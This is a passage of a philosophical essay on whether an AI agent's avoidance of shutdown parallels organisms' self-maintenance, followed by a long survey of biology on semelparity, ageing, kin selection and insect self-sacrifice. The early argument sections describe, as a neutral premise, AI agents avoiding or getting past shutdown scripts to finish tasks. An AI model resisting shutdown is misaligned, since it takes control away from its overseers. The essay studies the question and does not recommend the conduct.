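The parity argument about survival extends Dennett's argument. He didn't make this extension himself, and nobody appears to have published it in the form set out below.

His robot illustrates the extension, because it would have to take extremely good care of itself. If it had a 1% chance of destruction each year, its chance of lasting 400 years would be 0.99^400, or less than 2%. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance would be about 67%. Somebody who watched the robot for a century without knowing about the capsule might well mistake survival for its goal. But if it were wearing out and a newer robot offered to take the capsule, it would hand you over and stop maintaining itself, provided you had designed it well.

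A defender of parity thinks that an organism is in the robot's position, with genes in place of the sleeper.

The closest published argument about organisms and machines comes from environmental ethics, where philosophers disagree about whether things can be good or bad for a tree. Moosavi's *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* describes the debate. Paul Taylor argued that a tree's goals are its own, whereas a machine's goals derive from ours. John Basl and Ronald Sandler replied that "derive" could mean two things, and that the machine's goals are no less its own under either meaning.

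Being built to serve something else could mean having a goal that can't be explained without mentioning somebody else's intentions. Such a goal can still be one's own, as when a woman wants to be a doctor because her parents steered her toward medicine. It could also mean existing for others to use. Farmers breed sheep for their own purposes, and a broken leg is still bad for the sheep. According to a review of Basl's book *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, if deliberate design ruled out having purposes, trees designed by God would have none.

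Basl and Sandler's subject is whether a thing has interests, which is not the same as whether its self-preservation is real concern for itself. The argument about concern runs as follows:

1. An AI agent that avoids shutdown so that it can finish a task maintains itself in the service of a further end. (This is usually meant in the reasoning sense, and sometimes in the conditional sense.)
2. An organism also maintains itself in the service of a further end, the replication of its genes. (The gene-centred view supports this in the historical sense.)
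3. If a feature disqualifies one system's self-maintenance as real concern, it disqualifies that of any other system with the same feature. (This applies only if "instrumental" has the same sense in both cases.)
4. Therefore, serving a further end disqualifies both the agent and the organism, or it disqualifies neither.

As the labels in brackets show, "serving a further end" can mean one thing for the agent and another for a bacterium. The argument works only if we keep to one sense throughout, because otherwise the two have no common feature for premise 3 to apply to.

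| Sense of "instrumental" | AI agent that avoids shutdown | Organism |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | Yes, if avoiding interruptions helped it to earn rewards in training | Yes |
| Conditional | Yes, if it stops resisting once the task is done | Only if it stops maintaining itself once that no longer helps its genes |
| Reasoning | Yes, if it plans around shutdown for the sake of the task | No for bacteria, sometimes for people |

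Dennett's original argument doesn't have this problem. His opponents called the robot's meaning derived because of where it came from, and he called ours derived for the same reason. But *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* attributes resistance to shutdown to what a system is doing now, pursuing goals with tools and an awareness of its situation, and not to a survival instinct. A history of selection in organisms isn't parallel to this current activity.

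### Where the historical version applies

The historical version is more promising against critics of AI who object to the source of its goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls AI "allotelic", meaning that its goals come from outside, from its users. It also traces an organism's drive to natural selection, which eliminated variants that didn't survive and reproduce well enough. A defender of parity can ask why selection doesn't count as an outside source too.

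One answer is that users have goals to pass on, whereas selection doesn't want anything. But this repeats the missing-engineer objection, to which Dennett's reply seems adequate. A better answer is that users can ask for anything, from a pie recipe to a tax return, while selection favours only what helps organisms to survive and reproduce. An organism's goals are therefore much more closely tied to its own continuation than an AI's are. That is a real difference in what the goals are, but not in whether they have an outside source. A defender of parity will also point out that an organism's goals are tied to reproduction as well as survival, and that the two can conflict.

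*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) contrasts organisms with AI without mentioning natural selection. An oak grows, feeds itself and reproduces because it is in its nature to do so. An AI's goals, like a bed's function, come from the people who make and use it, although the materials in the bed or the computer keep their own natural tendencies. On this view an end is intrinsic if it comes from a thing's nature, so a defender of parity would have to show that evolutionary history is relevant. But reproduction is one of the oak's natural activities, alongside growth and nutrition, and listing them together leaves open whether the oak reproduces to continue its kind of life or whether reproduction is what the rest of its life is for.

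Bekkers and Ciaunica base their contrast between organisms and silicon on the idea that an organism's purpose is inseparable from its matter. A defender of parity can accept this. Even if every molecule in a cell helps keep it alive, cells of this kind may still exist because staying alive helped genes to spread.

### Three possible conclusions

Suppose an AI agent and a bacterium both maintain themselves for a further end, in the same sense of "instrumental". We might conclude that neither has real concern for its existence, that both can have such concern, or only that serving a further end isn't what separates them.

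We can see which of these conclusions follows by considering three possibilities. The first is that real concern requires feeling, and neither the bacterium nor the agent feels anything. The second is that a system only has to adjust its behaviour to keep itself going, so both have real concern. The third is that a system has to produce its own body, so the bacterium has real concern and the agent doesn't. Both could serve a further end in all three cases, so the fact that they do doesn't establish which case is true. It does establish that serving a further end isn't what separates them, but the other conclusions need more support.

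We can conclude that neither has real concern only if we also assume that serving a further end rules it out. This assumption is hard to believe in the historical sense. A woman who jumps back from a speeding car fears death partly because such fears helped her ancestors pass on their genes. If that history ruled out real concern, nobody has ever been really concerned about staying alive. Most people would sooner give up the assumption. It is more plausible in the reasoning sense, but in that sense it doesn't apply to the bacterium.

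To conclude that both organisms and AIs can have real concern, we would need an account of what concern requires and a reason to think that an AI could meet those requirements. Dennett didn't offer a general theory of concern, as he did for meaning. In his view, what an item on a shopping list means depends on its role in a larger scheme of purposes, whether the list is on paper or in somebody's head. That theory allowed him to say that both people and robots have real meaning.

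On Basl's account of interests, something is good for an organism if it promotes one of the organism's ends, and a history of selection determines those ends. Basl accepts that artefacts then have interests too, though he thinks these are not morally important. Critics such as Joel Feinberg see this as a sign that the argument has gone wrong, since even a chef's knife would have interests.

Moosavi agrees that organisms have ends but denies that a history of selection is enough to give anything an end or an interest. Some clay crystals copy themselves and may meet the conditions for natural selection, yet nobody thinks they have ends. Moosavi also asks who benefits when something achieves its end. Eyes are for seeing, but the person benefits from seeing, not the eyes. An exercise routine is meant to make somebody fitter, and the routine itself gains nothing.

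This objection is a problem for both sides. When an agent gets past a shutdown script and finishes its list of problems, perhaps only the user benefits. But when a bacterium patches its membrane, a strict gene-centred biologist could say that its genes benefit, and the enactivist needs a reason to say that the bacterium does. Even such a reason would show only that survival is good for the bacterium, not that the bacterium is concerned about surviving, since sharpening might be good for a knife that isn't concerned about it.

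The most modest of the three conclusions is that serving a further end doesn't separate organisms from AI. Enactivists could accept this and still say that what matters is whether a system produces itself. But it would remove a common reason for dismissing an AI's self-preservation, which is that the AI stays on only for the sake of something else.

An enactivist might reply that an AI agent survives *only* for its task, while an organism's survival may have helped its genes and still be an end in itself. The historical version of the argument doesn't settle this, because it explains why organisms maintain themselves but not whether they would continue once doing so no longer helped their genes. For that we need cases in which survival doesn't help an organism reproduce. The dying wheat plant seems to support parity, while the mule's healing wounds seem to count against it.

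## Evidence from animals and plants that die after reproducing once

A sockeye salmon hatches in an Alaskan stream, spends several years at sea, returns to the same stream to spawn, and dies a week or two later. Biologists call this pattern of reproducing once and then dying semelparity. Annual plants are also semelparous, as is a species of bamboo that can grow for up to 120 years before it flowers and dies.

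A salmon's death after breeding isn't enough to show what its survival was for, because the fish may simply have worn itself out. Hendry and Berg estimated in 1999 that a female sockeye uses 74.1% of her energy on breeding and a male uses 66.1%. To use such cases in the parity argument, we need to know why natural selection would favour a fatal effort, and whether the fish would live on if it were prevented from breeding.

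### Cole's puzzle and its solution

In 1954, the ecologist Lamont Cole compared plants that breed once with plants that breed every year. Suppose a perennial produces 10 young a year and never dies. After one year there are 11 plants, the parent and its 10 young. An annual that produces 11 young and then dies also leaves 11 plants, so both populations grow elevenfold each year. Cole concluded that, for an annual, becoming a perennial would be "exactly equivalent to adding one individual to the average litter size" (quoted in Gleeson 1987, *Fitness, Reproductive Value, and Cole's Result*). Producing one more seed seems to take far fewer resources than living forever, so the puzzle was why any plant or animal breeds more than once.

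The classroom exercise *Life History Trade-Offs* points out that the puzzle rests on a hidden assumption that every seed survives its first year, when most don't. Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, solved the puzzle by allowing for different death rates among young and adults.

Let c be the chance that a newborn survives to breed the next year, and P the chance that an adult survives to breed again. A repeat breeder with a brood of B then leaves cB + P breeders for next year, counting itself. A one-time breeder with a brood of B′ leaves cB′. The one-time breeder's descendants multiply faster if

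cB′ > cB + P, or B′ − B > P/c.

If half of the adults survive the year but only 1% of the young do, P/c is 0.5/0.01, so a parent that dies after breeding must produce 50 extra young to match one that may live to breed again. If half of the young also survive, P/c is 0.5/0.5, and one extra is enough. Cole's example also gives one, because it assumes that all adults and young survive.

Gleeson explains the result in terms of reproductive value, which is roughly how much an individual can be expected to add to future generations. An adult with a 50% chance of surviving to next year counts as half a breeder, and so do 50 newborns together if each has a 1% chance. The calculation gives the parent's survival no weight of its own. But it includes only how fast each kind of organism multiplies, so it can explain why fatal breeding spreads but can't show that survival has no other worth to a salmon.

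### A test on Mount Kenya

Two related giant lobelias grow high on Mount Kenya. *Lobelia telekii* grows on dry slopes and dies after flowering once, while *Lobelia keniensis* tends to grow on wetter ground and flowers repeatedly. Both take an estimated 40 to 60 years to reach flowering size. In *Evolution of semelparity in Mount Kenya lobelias*, Young (1990) used eight years of records on marked plants to work out where flowering once and dying would leave more offspring than flowering repeatedly.

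Lobelias don't flower every year, so Young used a version of the model that includes Z, the number of years between flowerings. If P is a repeat breeder's chance of surviving one year, its chance of living from one flowering to the next is P^Z. Counting the first, its expected number of flowerings is 1 + P^Z + P^(2Z) + …, which equals 1/(1 − P^Z). In a stable population, a plant that flowers only once has to produce that many times as much seed as a repeat breeder does in one flowering.

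| Site of the repeat breeder | Yearly adult survival | Years between flowerings | Increase in output needed for fatal flowering to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wetter | 0.988 | 7 to 8 | about 13 times |
| Drier | 0.984 | 13.9 | about 5 times |
| Very dry | 0.972 | 16 | less than 3 times |

Young estimated that the one-time species produces three to five times as much when it flowers. That is far too little for the wetter site, barely enough for the drier one and sufficient for the very dry one, which lies in the kind of habitat where the one-time species grows. This fits the model, though the figures for the very dry site come from only 30 adults, three of which died in three and a half years.

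A rival explanation is that big displays attract pollinators out of proportion to their size, so a plant might do better by putting everything into one display. In *L. telekii*, a flower spike twice as big did carry about four times as many seeds. But Young had found in earlier experiments that a shortage of pollinators wasn't limiting the seed crop. Taller spikes also tended to grow in wetter places, which would explain their extra seeds.

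### The disposable soma theory

In 1977, the biologist Thomas Kirkwood applied similar reasoning to ageing. Cells constantly suffer damage, and repairing it takes energy that an organism could use to reproduce. According to Kirkwood's disposable soma theory, selection favours repair only to the extent that it increases reproduction. The soma is the body apart from the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm.

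Suppose predators and cold kill 90% of mice every year. Only one mouse in 1,000 would reach three, however well its body repaired itself. A gene for repairs that mattered only after that age would rarely help a mouse breed, and if the repairs took energy from earlier litters, selection would work against the gene.

*Reproductive Suicide* (Gems, Kern and colleagues, 2021) argues that in many one-time breeders, the body actively takes its own organs apart and uses the material for breeding. Up to 90% of the nitrogen in a grain of wheat or rice comes from the plant's dying tissues. As a lamprey matures, it breaks down its intestine, its liver and the muscle of its body wall, but not its heart. This process differs from the one in Kirkwood's theory, where random damage builds up because the body invests too little in repair. A spawning salmon can seem like the extreme case of that theory, since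 it will not breed again and so has nothing to gain from repair, but the paper argues that this misdescribes what happens.

Gems and colleagues compare this to demolition in which engineers keep a building standing while they strip out whatever they can reuse. A dying leaf dismantles its chloroplasts early on, but its mitochondria, which supply energy, keep working until the final stages. The leaf has to stay alive for the plant to salvage its nitrogen, so its cells maintain themselves partly because this helps to destroy them.

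### What happens when something prevents breeding

If breeding causes these deaths, preventing it should delay them. Gems and colleagues have collected the results for a range of species.

| Organism | Intervention | Usual lifespan | Lifespan afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokanee salmon, both sexes | Castration before spawning | 4.8 years | 8.5 years |
| Brown antechinus, male | Capture before mating | 1 year | 3 years |
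| Caribbean two-spot octopus, female | Removal of the optic glands | 51 days from egg-laying | 277 days from egg-laying |
| European eel | No journey to the sea | about 9 years | 55 years and 88 years |
| Soybean | Removal of flowers | 119 days | 179 days |
| Nematode worm, hermaphrodite | Destruction of the germ cells | 19.4 days | 31.8 days |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the soybean and nematode figures are averages, the salmon and octopus figures are maximums, and the eel figures come from two animals, one of which lived in a well.

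The salmon result comes from Robertson's 1961 work on kokanee, a form of sockeye that spends its whole life in fresh water. As a salmon matures, hormones from its gonads raise its level of corticosteroids. These stress hormones release energy for breeding but also weaken the immune system, and the liver, kidneys, heart and gut deteriorate rapidly. When Robertson castrated fish before they spawned, their corticosteroid levels didn't surge. Kokanee don't migrate from the ocean, so exhaustion from that journey can't fully explain why salmon die.

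A maximum lifespan can depend on one unusual fish, but a later experiment suggests the same conclusion. Biologists sterilised kokanee with a hormone and released them into a lake. The treated fish made up a growing share of the catch at older ages, which suggests that some outlived the species' normal lifespan. However, far fewer treated than untreated fish were caught overall, so many treated fish probably died young.

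The brown antechinus is a mouse-like Australian marsupial. In their only breeding season, males stop eating and mate for up to eight hours at a time, fuelled by glucose that corticosteroids prompt their bodies to make. Most die within two or three weeks, many from infections or internal bleeding. In 1980, Bradley, McDonald and Lee injected some males with cortisol, a corticosteroid, and others with salt water. Only the cortisol caused ulcers, bleeding and liver abscesses. Wild females also had high corticosteroid levels in the breeding season, but their blood could bind more of the hormone, which kept the level of unbound hormone from rising as it did in males.

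Castrating the males or capturing them before they mate can prevent their deaths. Woolley found in 1966 that captive males that lived past the breeding season regained their thick fur, which helps them stay alive, but never produced sperm again.

### The octopus that starts eating again

A female octopus guards her eggs without eating and dies by about the time they hatch. In 1977, the psychologist Jerome Wodinsky removed the optic glands, a pair of small glands between the eyes, from brooding mothers that had already stopped feeding. *Multiple optic gland signaling pathways implicated* (Wang and Ragsdale, 2018) recounts that the mothers abandoned their eggs, started eating again, gained weight and lived 5.75 months longer than mothers with intact glands, and that some mated again.

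Wang and Ragsdale followed 16 brooding female octopuses of a Californian species. The mothers ate for about eight days and then fasted for about 11, although live crabs were within reach. Then they left their eggs and rapidly declined. Some slammed into the corners of the tank until they had deep wounds, and a few ate the tips of their own arms. Hunger alone doesn't explain this, because females of another species have survived more than 38 days without food, and starving octopuses remain alert and active.

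Biologists had long looked for a single hormone behind this decline. Wang and Ragsdale measured which genes were active in the glands at each stage and found several signalling systems changing at once. Genes for some peptides (short proteins) that affect feeding became less active after mating, while genes for making steroids became more active. A follow-up study led by Wang linked the mothers' deaths to changes in how they process cholesterol, according to Coral Magazine's *Octopus Females Mate and Die in Self-Cannibalistic Death Spiral* (2022).

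It is less clear why selection would favour this. In Live Science's *Why octopus moms self-destruct*, Wang says the most likely reason is that octopuses are cannibals, so surviving older ones might eat the young. The mother's death would then itself protect the young, whereas in salmon the damage seems to be only a side effect of the effort of reproducing. But a mother that lived on and ate only other mothers' young would seem to pass on even more of her genes, unless she couldn't tell them from her own.

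### The nematode complication

The nematode *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, shows that these results can't all be explained just by organisms putting the energy they don't spend on breeding into repairing their bodies.

Hsin and Kenyon (1999), in *Signals from the reproductive system regulate the lifespan of C. elegans*, used a laser to kill the cells in young worms that would have given rise to eggs and sperm. The worms lived about 60% longer. In other worms, Hsin and Kenyon killed the two cells that grow into the rest of the gonad. The germ cells can't develop without it, so these worms had no reproductive system, and they lived no longer than normal.

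Neither the worms without germ cells nor the worms without the whole gonad could breed, so neither group used resources on breeding. If saving those resources lengthened life, both groups should have lived longer, but only the worms without germ cells did. Hsin and Kenyon concluded that signals from the germ cells shorten the worm's life and signals from the rest of the gonad lengthen it, so the two effects roughly cancel out when both tissues are missing. Killing the germ cells doesn't lengthen life in mutants without DAF-16, a protein that controls the activity of many genes.

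Patel and colleagues (2002) found a similar effect on growth in *Evolution of germ-line signals that regulate growth and aging in nematodes*. Worms without germ cells become giants, even in mutants that couldn't fertilise their own eggs. This suggests that germ cells limit growth through a signal rather than by using up material.

Salmon may rely on a signal of this kind too. *Sex steroid production associated with puberty is absent in germ cell-free salmon* reports on Atlantic salmon kept in conditions that bring on early maturity. Of the 45 normal males, 66.7% began to mature, but none of the 28 males without germ cells did. Atlantic salmon can survive spawning, and the experiment didn't measure lifespan. But if Pacific salmon work the same way, a fish without germ cells would never produce the hormones that set off its decline.

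The ablation experiment can't rule out the resource explanation, because losing the whole gonad might free up energy but also harm the worm in some way that cancels the benefit. But Gems and colleagues point out that mutations that stop the worm's sperm from working don't lengthen its life either. This need not refute Kirkwood's theory, which is about why selection favours limited repair. The body could use a signal from the gonad to set that limit.

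Gems and colleagues think that *C. elegans* is a one-time breeder like the salmon. Most of these worms are hermaphrodites, which fertilise their own eggs. After a hermaphrodite runs out of sperm, it keeps converting its intestine into yolk and releases the yolk, which larvae eat and grow better on. Killing the germ cells keeps the intestine from wasting away. Three hermaphrodite species, including *C. elegans*, each have a close relative that has females instead of hermaphrodites, and unmated females of those relatives don't waste away like this. Killing the germ cells lengthened life by 81.5% to 109.4% in the hermaphrodites but by only 14.5% to 30.6% in the females. This is good evidence that stopping a destructive breeding programme accounts for much of the longer life, though it doesn't explain why worms without any gonad don't live longer too.

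### Two readings of the castrated salmon

These cases support the gene-centred view's implication that self-maintenance is instrumental in the historical sense, meaning that it exists because it served reproduction. In the lobelias, selection also seems to have adjusted how long a plant maintains itself to how much more seed it could expect to produce. These findings are hard to reconcile with Jaeger's claim that every organism's primary goal is to stay alive. Every healthy mother of the octopus species fasts, so the behaviour isn't an occasional exception.

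The octopus is also a problem for the enactivist account of norms, which holds that things are good or bad for an organism because of what it needs to continue existing. By that standard, her refusal to eat is a fatal mistake. Yet nothing in her has malfunctioned, and it takes surgery to make her eat. Enactivists can fairly reply that she must still maintain herself while she is alive, so self-maintenance is still part of what she is. But they can't derive all of her norms from her own continued existence unless they count her lineage as the thing that maintains itself.

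These experiments give no evidence that organisms reason about their survival as a means to reproduction. The octopus is probably the most intelligent animal in the table, but removing a female's optic glands was enough to make her abandon her eggs, so we don't need to suppose that she had decided to die for them.

The conditional sense is harder to settle because both sides can cite salmon as evidence. A defender of parity would argue that an ordinary salmon maintains its body for years and then breaks it down to fuel breeding, much like an AI agent that avoids shutdown until it has delivered its report. On this view, castration only prevents the event that would have ended the salmon's self-maintenance.

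An enactivist would cite castrated salmon, which keep feeding and fighting off infections for years after they would normally have died, even though they will never breed and their survival does nothing for their genes. If salmon maintained themselves only while this served reproduction, these fish should have stopped. Salmon seem to maintain themselves unless breeding interferes.

In the earlier calculation, an AI agent's reason to avoid shutdown disappeared once its task was done. It would also disappear if somebody deleted a file the agent needed to finish the task. The agent's chance of success would then be zero whether or not it kept running, so staying on would be worth 0V − 0V = 0. The agent's self-preservation should therefore lapse when its goal is either complete or out of reach, whereas the salmon's lapses only when it breeds.

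A defender of parity can reply that the agent would also carry on if it didn't know about the file. The salmon can't find out that it is sterile. Selection couldn't have given it a tendency to give up when sterile, since a salmon without gonads leaves no descendants whatever it does. Its body in effect follows a rule to keep itself going until the hormones of maturity arrive, and that rule helped its ancestors reproduce.

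This explains well why castrated salmon keep maintaining themselves, but they still differ from the agent. The agent would stop maintaining itself if it learned that the file was gone, whereas a salmon's self-maintenance depends on a signal that normally accompanies breeding, not on its prospects of breeding. One-time breeders stop maintaining themselves when stopping helps them breed, but not merely because they can no longer breed, so they meet half of the definition of the conditional sense.

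Some of the experiments test this better than others. Wodinsky's octopuses could mate again, and the eel in the well might still have bred if it had reached the sea, so their extra months or years could have served reproduction. The castrated salmon, the male antechinuses that no longer made sperm and the worms without germ cells had no prospect of reproducing.

Most familiar animals breed more than once, and preventing them from breeding affects their lifespan less, and less consistently, than it does in species that breed only once. In the studies that Gems and colleagues collected, castration lengthened the lives of male rats by about 6% to 22%, while removing the ovaries shortened the lives of female rats and mice by about 10%. Gems and colleagues argue that ageing in repeat breeders involves milder versions of the same processes. Even so, a rat that can't breed maintains itself in much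 the same way as one that can, so it is more like the mule, whose wounds heal, than the dying wheat plant. A sterile worker bee also maintains herself, though her survival may still benefit her genes through the relatives she helps.

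## Evidence from sterile workers and self-sacrifice for kin

A worker honeybee rarely has offspring, and stinging a mammal kills her. Her genes can still spread because her mother, the queen, produces siblings that share many of them. By contrast, a castrated salmon's survival does nothing for its genes. To find out whether a worker maintains herself only while this serves her genes, we have to count what she does for her relatives.

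### Hamilton's rule

A gene that makes an animal help its relatives spreads if it leaves more copies than other versions of the gene do. As *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* explains, it makes no difference to the gene's spread whether those copies are in the helper or in the relatives it helps. Inclusive fitness, the measure that the biologist William Hamilton introduced in 1964, therefore counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as on its own, and gives closer relatives more weight.

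The weight is relatedness, r, which is roughly the chance that a relative carries a copy of the same gene because both inherited it from a recent ancestor. In most animals it is 1/2 for an offspring or a full sibling and 1/4 for a half-sibling, a niece or a nephew. Hamilton's rule, as *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* states it, is that selection favours a social behaviour if

rb − c > 0,

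where c is the cost to the individual's own reproduction and b is the benefit to the relative's. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of her own to help her sister raise three more. Then rb − c is 0.5 × 3 − 1, or 0.5, so a gene for helping would spread. We get the same answer if we weight each chick by its relatedness to the helper. Three nieces and nephews at 1/4 each come to 0.75, while the chick she gave up would have counted for only 0.5.

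Now suppose a worker insect can save some of her siblings by dying in defence of the nest. If she lived, she could expect 0.2 offspring of her own, and her work would let the colony raise three more siblings. Her offspring and her full siblings are all related to her by 0.5. If her death saves S siblings, a gene for dying in this situation spreads if

0.5S > 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 3,

so S has to be more than 3.2. If they are only half-siblings, the condition becomes 0.25S > 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 3, and S has to be more than 3.4. The threshold hardly moves, because lower relatedness also reduces the value of the work she would have done.

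Most of what this worker loses by dying is the help she would have given. An old worker whose remaining help would add only half a sibling would have to save just over 0.7 siblings for selection to favor her sacrifice. So we should expect workers to risk more as they become less useful, and to stay alive when their deaths would save too few siblings.

The simple rule assumes that costs and benefits add up, so that two helpers do twice as much good as one, but often they don't. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* explains that biologists can make the rule exact by redefining b and c as statistical measures of how fitness varies with the trait. The exact version is true of all natural selection, even where relatives play no part, and *The inclusive fitness controversy* accepts that this leaves room for debate about what it explains. The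 simple version has done well in at least one test. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, researchers let the genes of robots evolve. The genes interacted, which ought to have made the simple 1964 rule less accurate, but it still predicted when altruism would evolve.

### How sterile workers evolve

A gene for sterility can spread even though sterile individuals leave no offspring. The queen and workers of a colony have similar genomes, and in many species a larva's food determines which she becomes. A queen can therefore carry and pass on a gene that would have made her sterile if she had become a worker.

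Biologists once thought that the way sex is determined in ants, bees and wasps explained why these insects have so many sterile workers. Fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males, as *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) describes. A male therefore has only one set of genes and passes all of it to every daughter. Full sisters share everything they got from their father and, on average, half of what they got from their mother, so their relatedness is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Because a female is more closely related to her full sisters than to her own daughters, it seemed that she would do better to stay at home and raise sisters.

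However, the queen also has sons, and a worker's relatedness to a brother is only 1/4, because he inherits no genes from her father. With equal numbers of sisters and brothers, her average relatedness to them is 1/2, the same as to her own offspring. A worker could raise this average by rearing mostly sisters, but if every colony did so, males would become scarce and each would father more young, which would cancel the advantage. Termites also have sterile workers, even though both sexes develop from fertilised eggs.

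Many biologists now give more weight to monogamy. Suppose a daughter could raise five offspring on her own. If her mother has mated with only one male, the daughter passes on more of her genes by staying if her help lets her mother raise six extra siblings. If her mother has mated equally with two males, the average relatedness of siblings falls from 1/2 to 3/8. Five offspring are then worth 5 × 0.5/0.375, or about 6.7 siblings, so the daughter would have to add seven.

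The historical evidence supports a role for monogamy, but more weakly than it first appears to. Hughes and colleagues inferred that societies with workers evolved eight separate times among ants, bees and wasps, each time from ancestors whose females mated once. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* argues that this pattern isn't surprising, because most ancestral species in the group seem to have been monogamous anyway. All eight ancestors also had haplodiploid sex determination, so the same method would identify that as a cause too.

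Mathematical models also give conflicting results on whether monogamy favours helping and sterility. In simulations from *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation* (Nonacs, 2011), helping often spread faster when females mated with several males, because a more varied brood was more likely to include a helper. Another analysis, which considered only genes that make workers either completely sterile or not sterile at all, found no consistent effect of monogamy on sterility. In *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, Davies and Gardner (2018) allowed for genes with intermediate effects and concluded that monogamy does favour sterility.

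Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, complains that some of the models without monogamy describe situations that never occurred in nature. The complaint is reasonable, and a recent model shows why it matters. In *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*, workers could evolve even if their mother had mated two or three times, provided that colonies grew fast enough. But at the growth rate the researchers measured in a paper wasp, workers could evolve only if their mother had mated just once. So monogamy was probably important in practice, even if it isn't strictly necessary.

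### Workers that destroy other workers' eggs

Workers of many species can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into sons, but they often leave this to the queen. Laying would be wasted effort for some of them, because other workers would remove the eggs. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* describes this behaviour, known as worker policing, which also includes attacks on workers whose ovaries are developing.

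A worker's relatedness is 1/2 to her own son, 3/8 to a full sister's son, 1/4 to a brother and 1/8 to a half-sister's son. Other things being equal, her genes spread most if she lays the eggs herself. If the queen has mated with many males, most of the other workers are her half-sisters, and a worker's genes spread more if she destroys their eggs and raises the queen's sons instead.

Relatedness can't fully explain why workers destroy one another's eggs. In the ant *Camponotus floridanus*, relatedness stays the same as a colony grows, but *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that workers start this policing only once the colony is large. Selection may also favor policing because egg-laying workers make the colony less productive. That explanation doesn't obviously fit this ant either, since its workers rarely lay eggs when there is a fertile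 queen. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* suggests that the ants might simply follow a rule of destroying unfamiliar eggs.

Policing shows that worker sterility isn't always a voluntary sacrifice. According to *The evolution of queen control over worker reproduction in the social Hymenoptera*, selection can favour either a gene that makes a worker refrain from laying or one that makes her destroy others' eggs. Policing also means that a worker gives up fewer expected offspring by dying. If nobody destroyed her eggs and she could expect two offspring instead of 0.2, her death would have to save more than five full siblings, instead of more than 3.2, for selection to favour it.

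### Workers that die defending the nest

A honeybee's sting has barbs that catch in the elastic skin of a mammal. When the bee leaves, the sting tears out of her abdomen, and she dies. The sting keeps pumping venom into the wound and gives off an alarm pheromone, a chemical signal that attracts more bees to the same target. *Envenomation Leads to Venom Protein Reduction and a Recovery Period* notes that bumblebees lack this adaptation.

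Honeybees sting less readily than their reputation suggests. *Division of labour during honeybee colony defence* (Ramirez-Moreno, Galizia and Nouvian, 2025) cites an experiment in which fewer than 3% of guard bees stung during a simulated attack. Bees become more likely to sting as the alarm pheromone builds up, but less likely at very high levels. This drop may keep a colony from losing more workers after enough have stung, or bees may never have evolved a response to such high levels because they never encountered them. Winter bees don't sting in response to the pheromone's main component. The bees that attack may be as young as seven days, which doesn't fit the idea that workers risk more as they become less useful.

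A honeybee may have no way to tell that stinging will kill her, but a stingless bee that bites an intruder can let go. In *Appetite for self-destruction*, Shackleton, Al Toufailia and colleagues (2014) tested whether Brazilian stingless bees would let go. They waved a felt flag in front of a nest until bees bit it, carried the flag away, and brushed the bees for five seconds. Then they gripped the wings of each remaining bee with forceps and pulled until she either let go or could no longer fly. In the six most aggressive species, between 7% and 83% of bees held on until the damage was fatal, with the highest figure in *Trigona hyalinata*. A bee of a related species bit a flag for almost 52 minutes. Three of the twelve species studied never attacked the flag, so not all stingless bees bite suicidally.

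The termite *Neocapritermes taracua* gives the clearest evidence that age matters. Its workers build up blue crystals in two pouches on their backs. When a worker fights an enemy, its body can burst, mixing the crystals with a secretion from its salivary glands. In *Molecular Mechanism of the Two-Component Suicidal Weapon of Neocapritermes taracua Old Workers*, Bourguignon, Šobotník and colleagues identified the crystals as an enzyme that turns mildly toxic compounds in the secretion into highly toxic ones. When researchers dabbed the mixture on rival termites, it paralysed 28% and killed 65%, according to National Geographic's *Aging termites put on suicide backpacks full of chemical weapons*.

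Šobotník, Bourguignon and colleagues (2012) found that as workers get older and collect less food, they carry more of these chemicals and burst more readily. *ATTACK OF THE EXPLODING TERMITES* describes their tests. Workers with blunter jaws had more crystal, and in staged fights workers with crystals burst sooner than young ones without. Removing the crystals from an old worker made its fluid much less toxic, and adding crystals to a young worker's fluid made it more toxic. The journalist Susan Milius reports the team's explanation that old workers have less left to contribute to the colony. Hamilton's rule gives the same result, since a worker that can add only half a sibling loses little by dying. The termite doesn't have to know this for its weapon to grow as it ages. *Crystal structure of blue laccase BP76, a unique termite suicidal defense weapon* (2024) reports that the stored enzyme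 stays active throughout a worker's life.

Some ants have independently evolved a similar defence. Workers of *Colobopsis explodens* rupture their own abdomens in fights over territory. Laciny, Zettel and colleagues named the species for this habit in *Colobopsis explodens sp. n.* (2018).

In all these cases an enemy is present, but the Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus* loses workers every evening without one. At sunset the colony closes its nest entrance, and between one and eight workers finish sealing it from outside, as Adam Tofilski and colleagues report in *Pre-emptive defensive self-sacrifice by ant workers* (2008). They kick sand into the hole for up to 50 minutes, until the entrance looks like the ground around it. Of 23 ants that stayed outside, only six survived the night. It isn't clear what the closed entrance keeps out. In *Puzzle of ants' suicide mission to protect the nest*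 (2008), Francis Ratnieks, who worked on the study, suggests other ants, parasites, predators or rainwater.

Popular Science's *Four intense ways insects sacrifice themselves for the good of the colony* quotes the researchers as saying that these ants were "part of a deliberate strategy of entrance closing". The ants outside were helping to hide the entrance and hadn't just arrived home late, so the researchers had good reason to rule out accidents. But "deliberate" suggests that the ants mean to die, which the observations don't show. An ant that kept kicking sand until the hole was full would end up outside whether or not it could foresee the result.

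### Dying ants and infected pupae

Heinze and Walter reported in 2010 that dying workers of the ant *Temnothorax unifasciatus* leave the nest hours or days before death and stay away from other ants. Uninfected workers that the researchers had fatally weakened with carbon dioxide also left, so the behavior doesn't depend on a parasite, such as a fungus, driving its host outside to spread. The most likely benefit of leaving is that a sick worker doesn't infect its nestmates.

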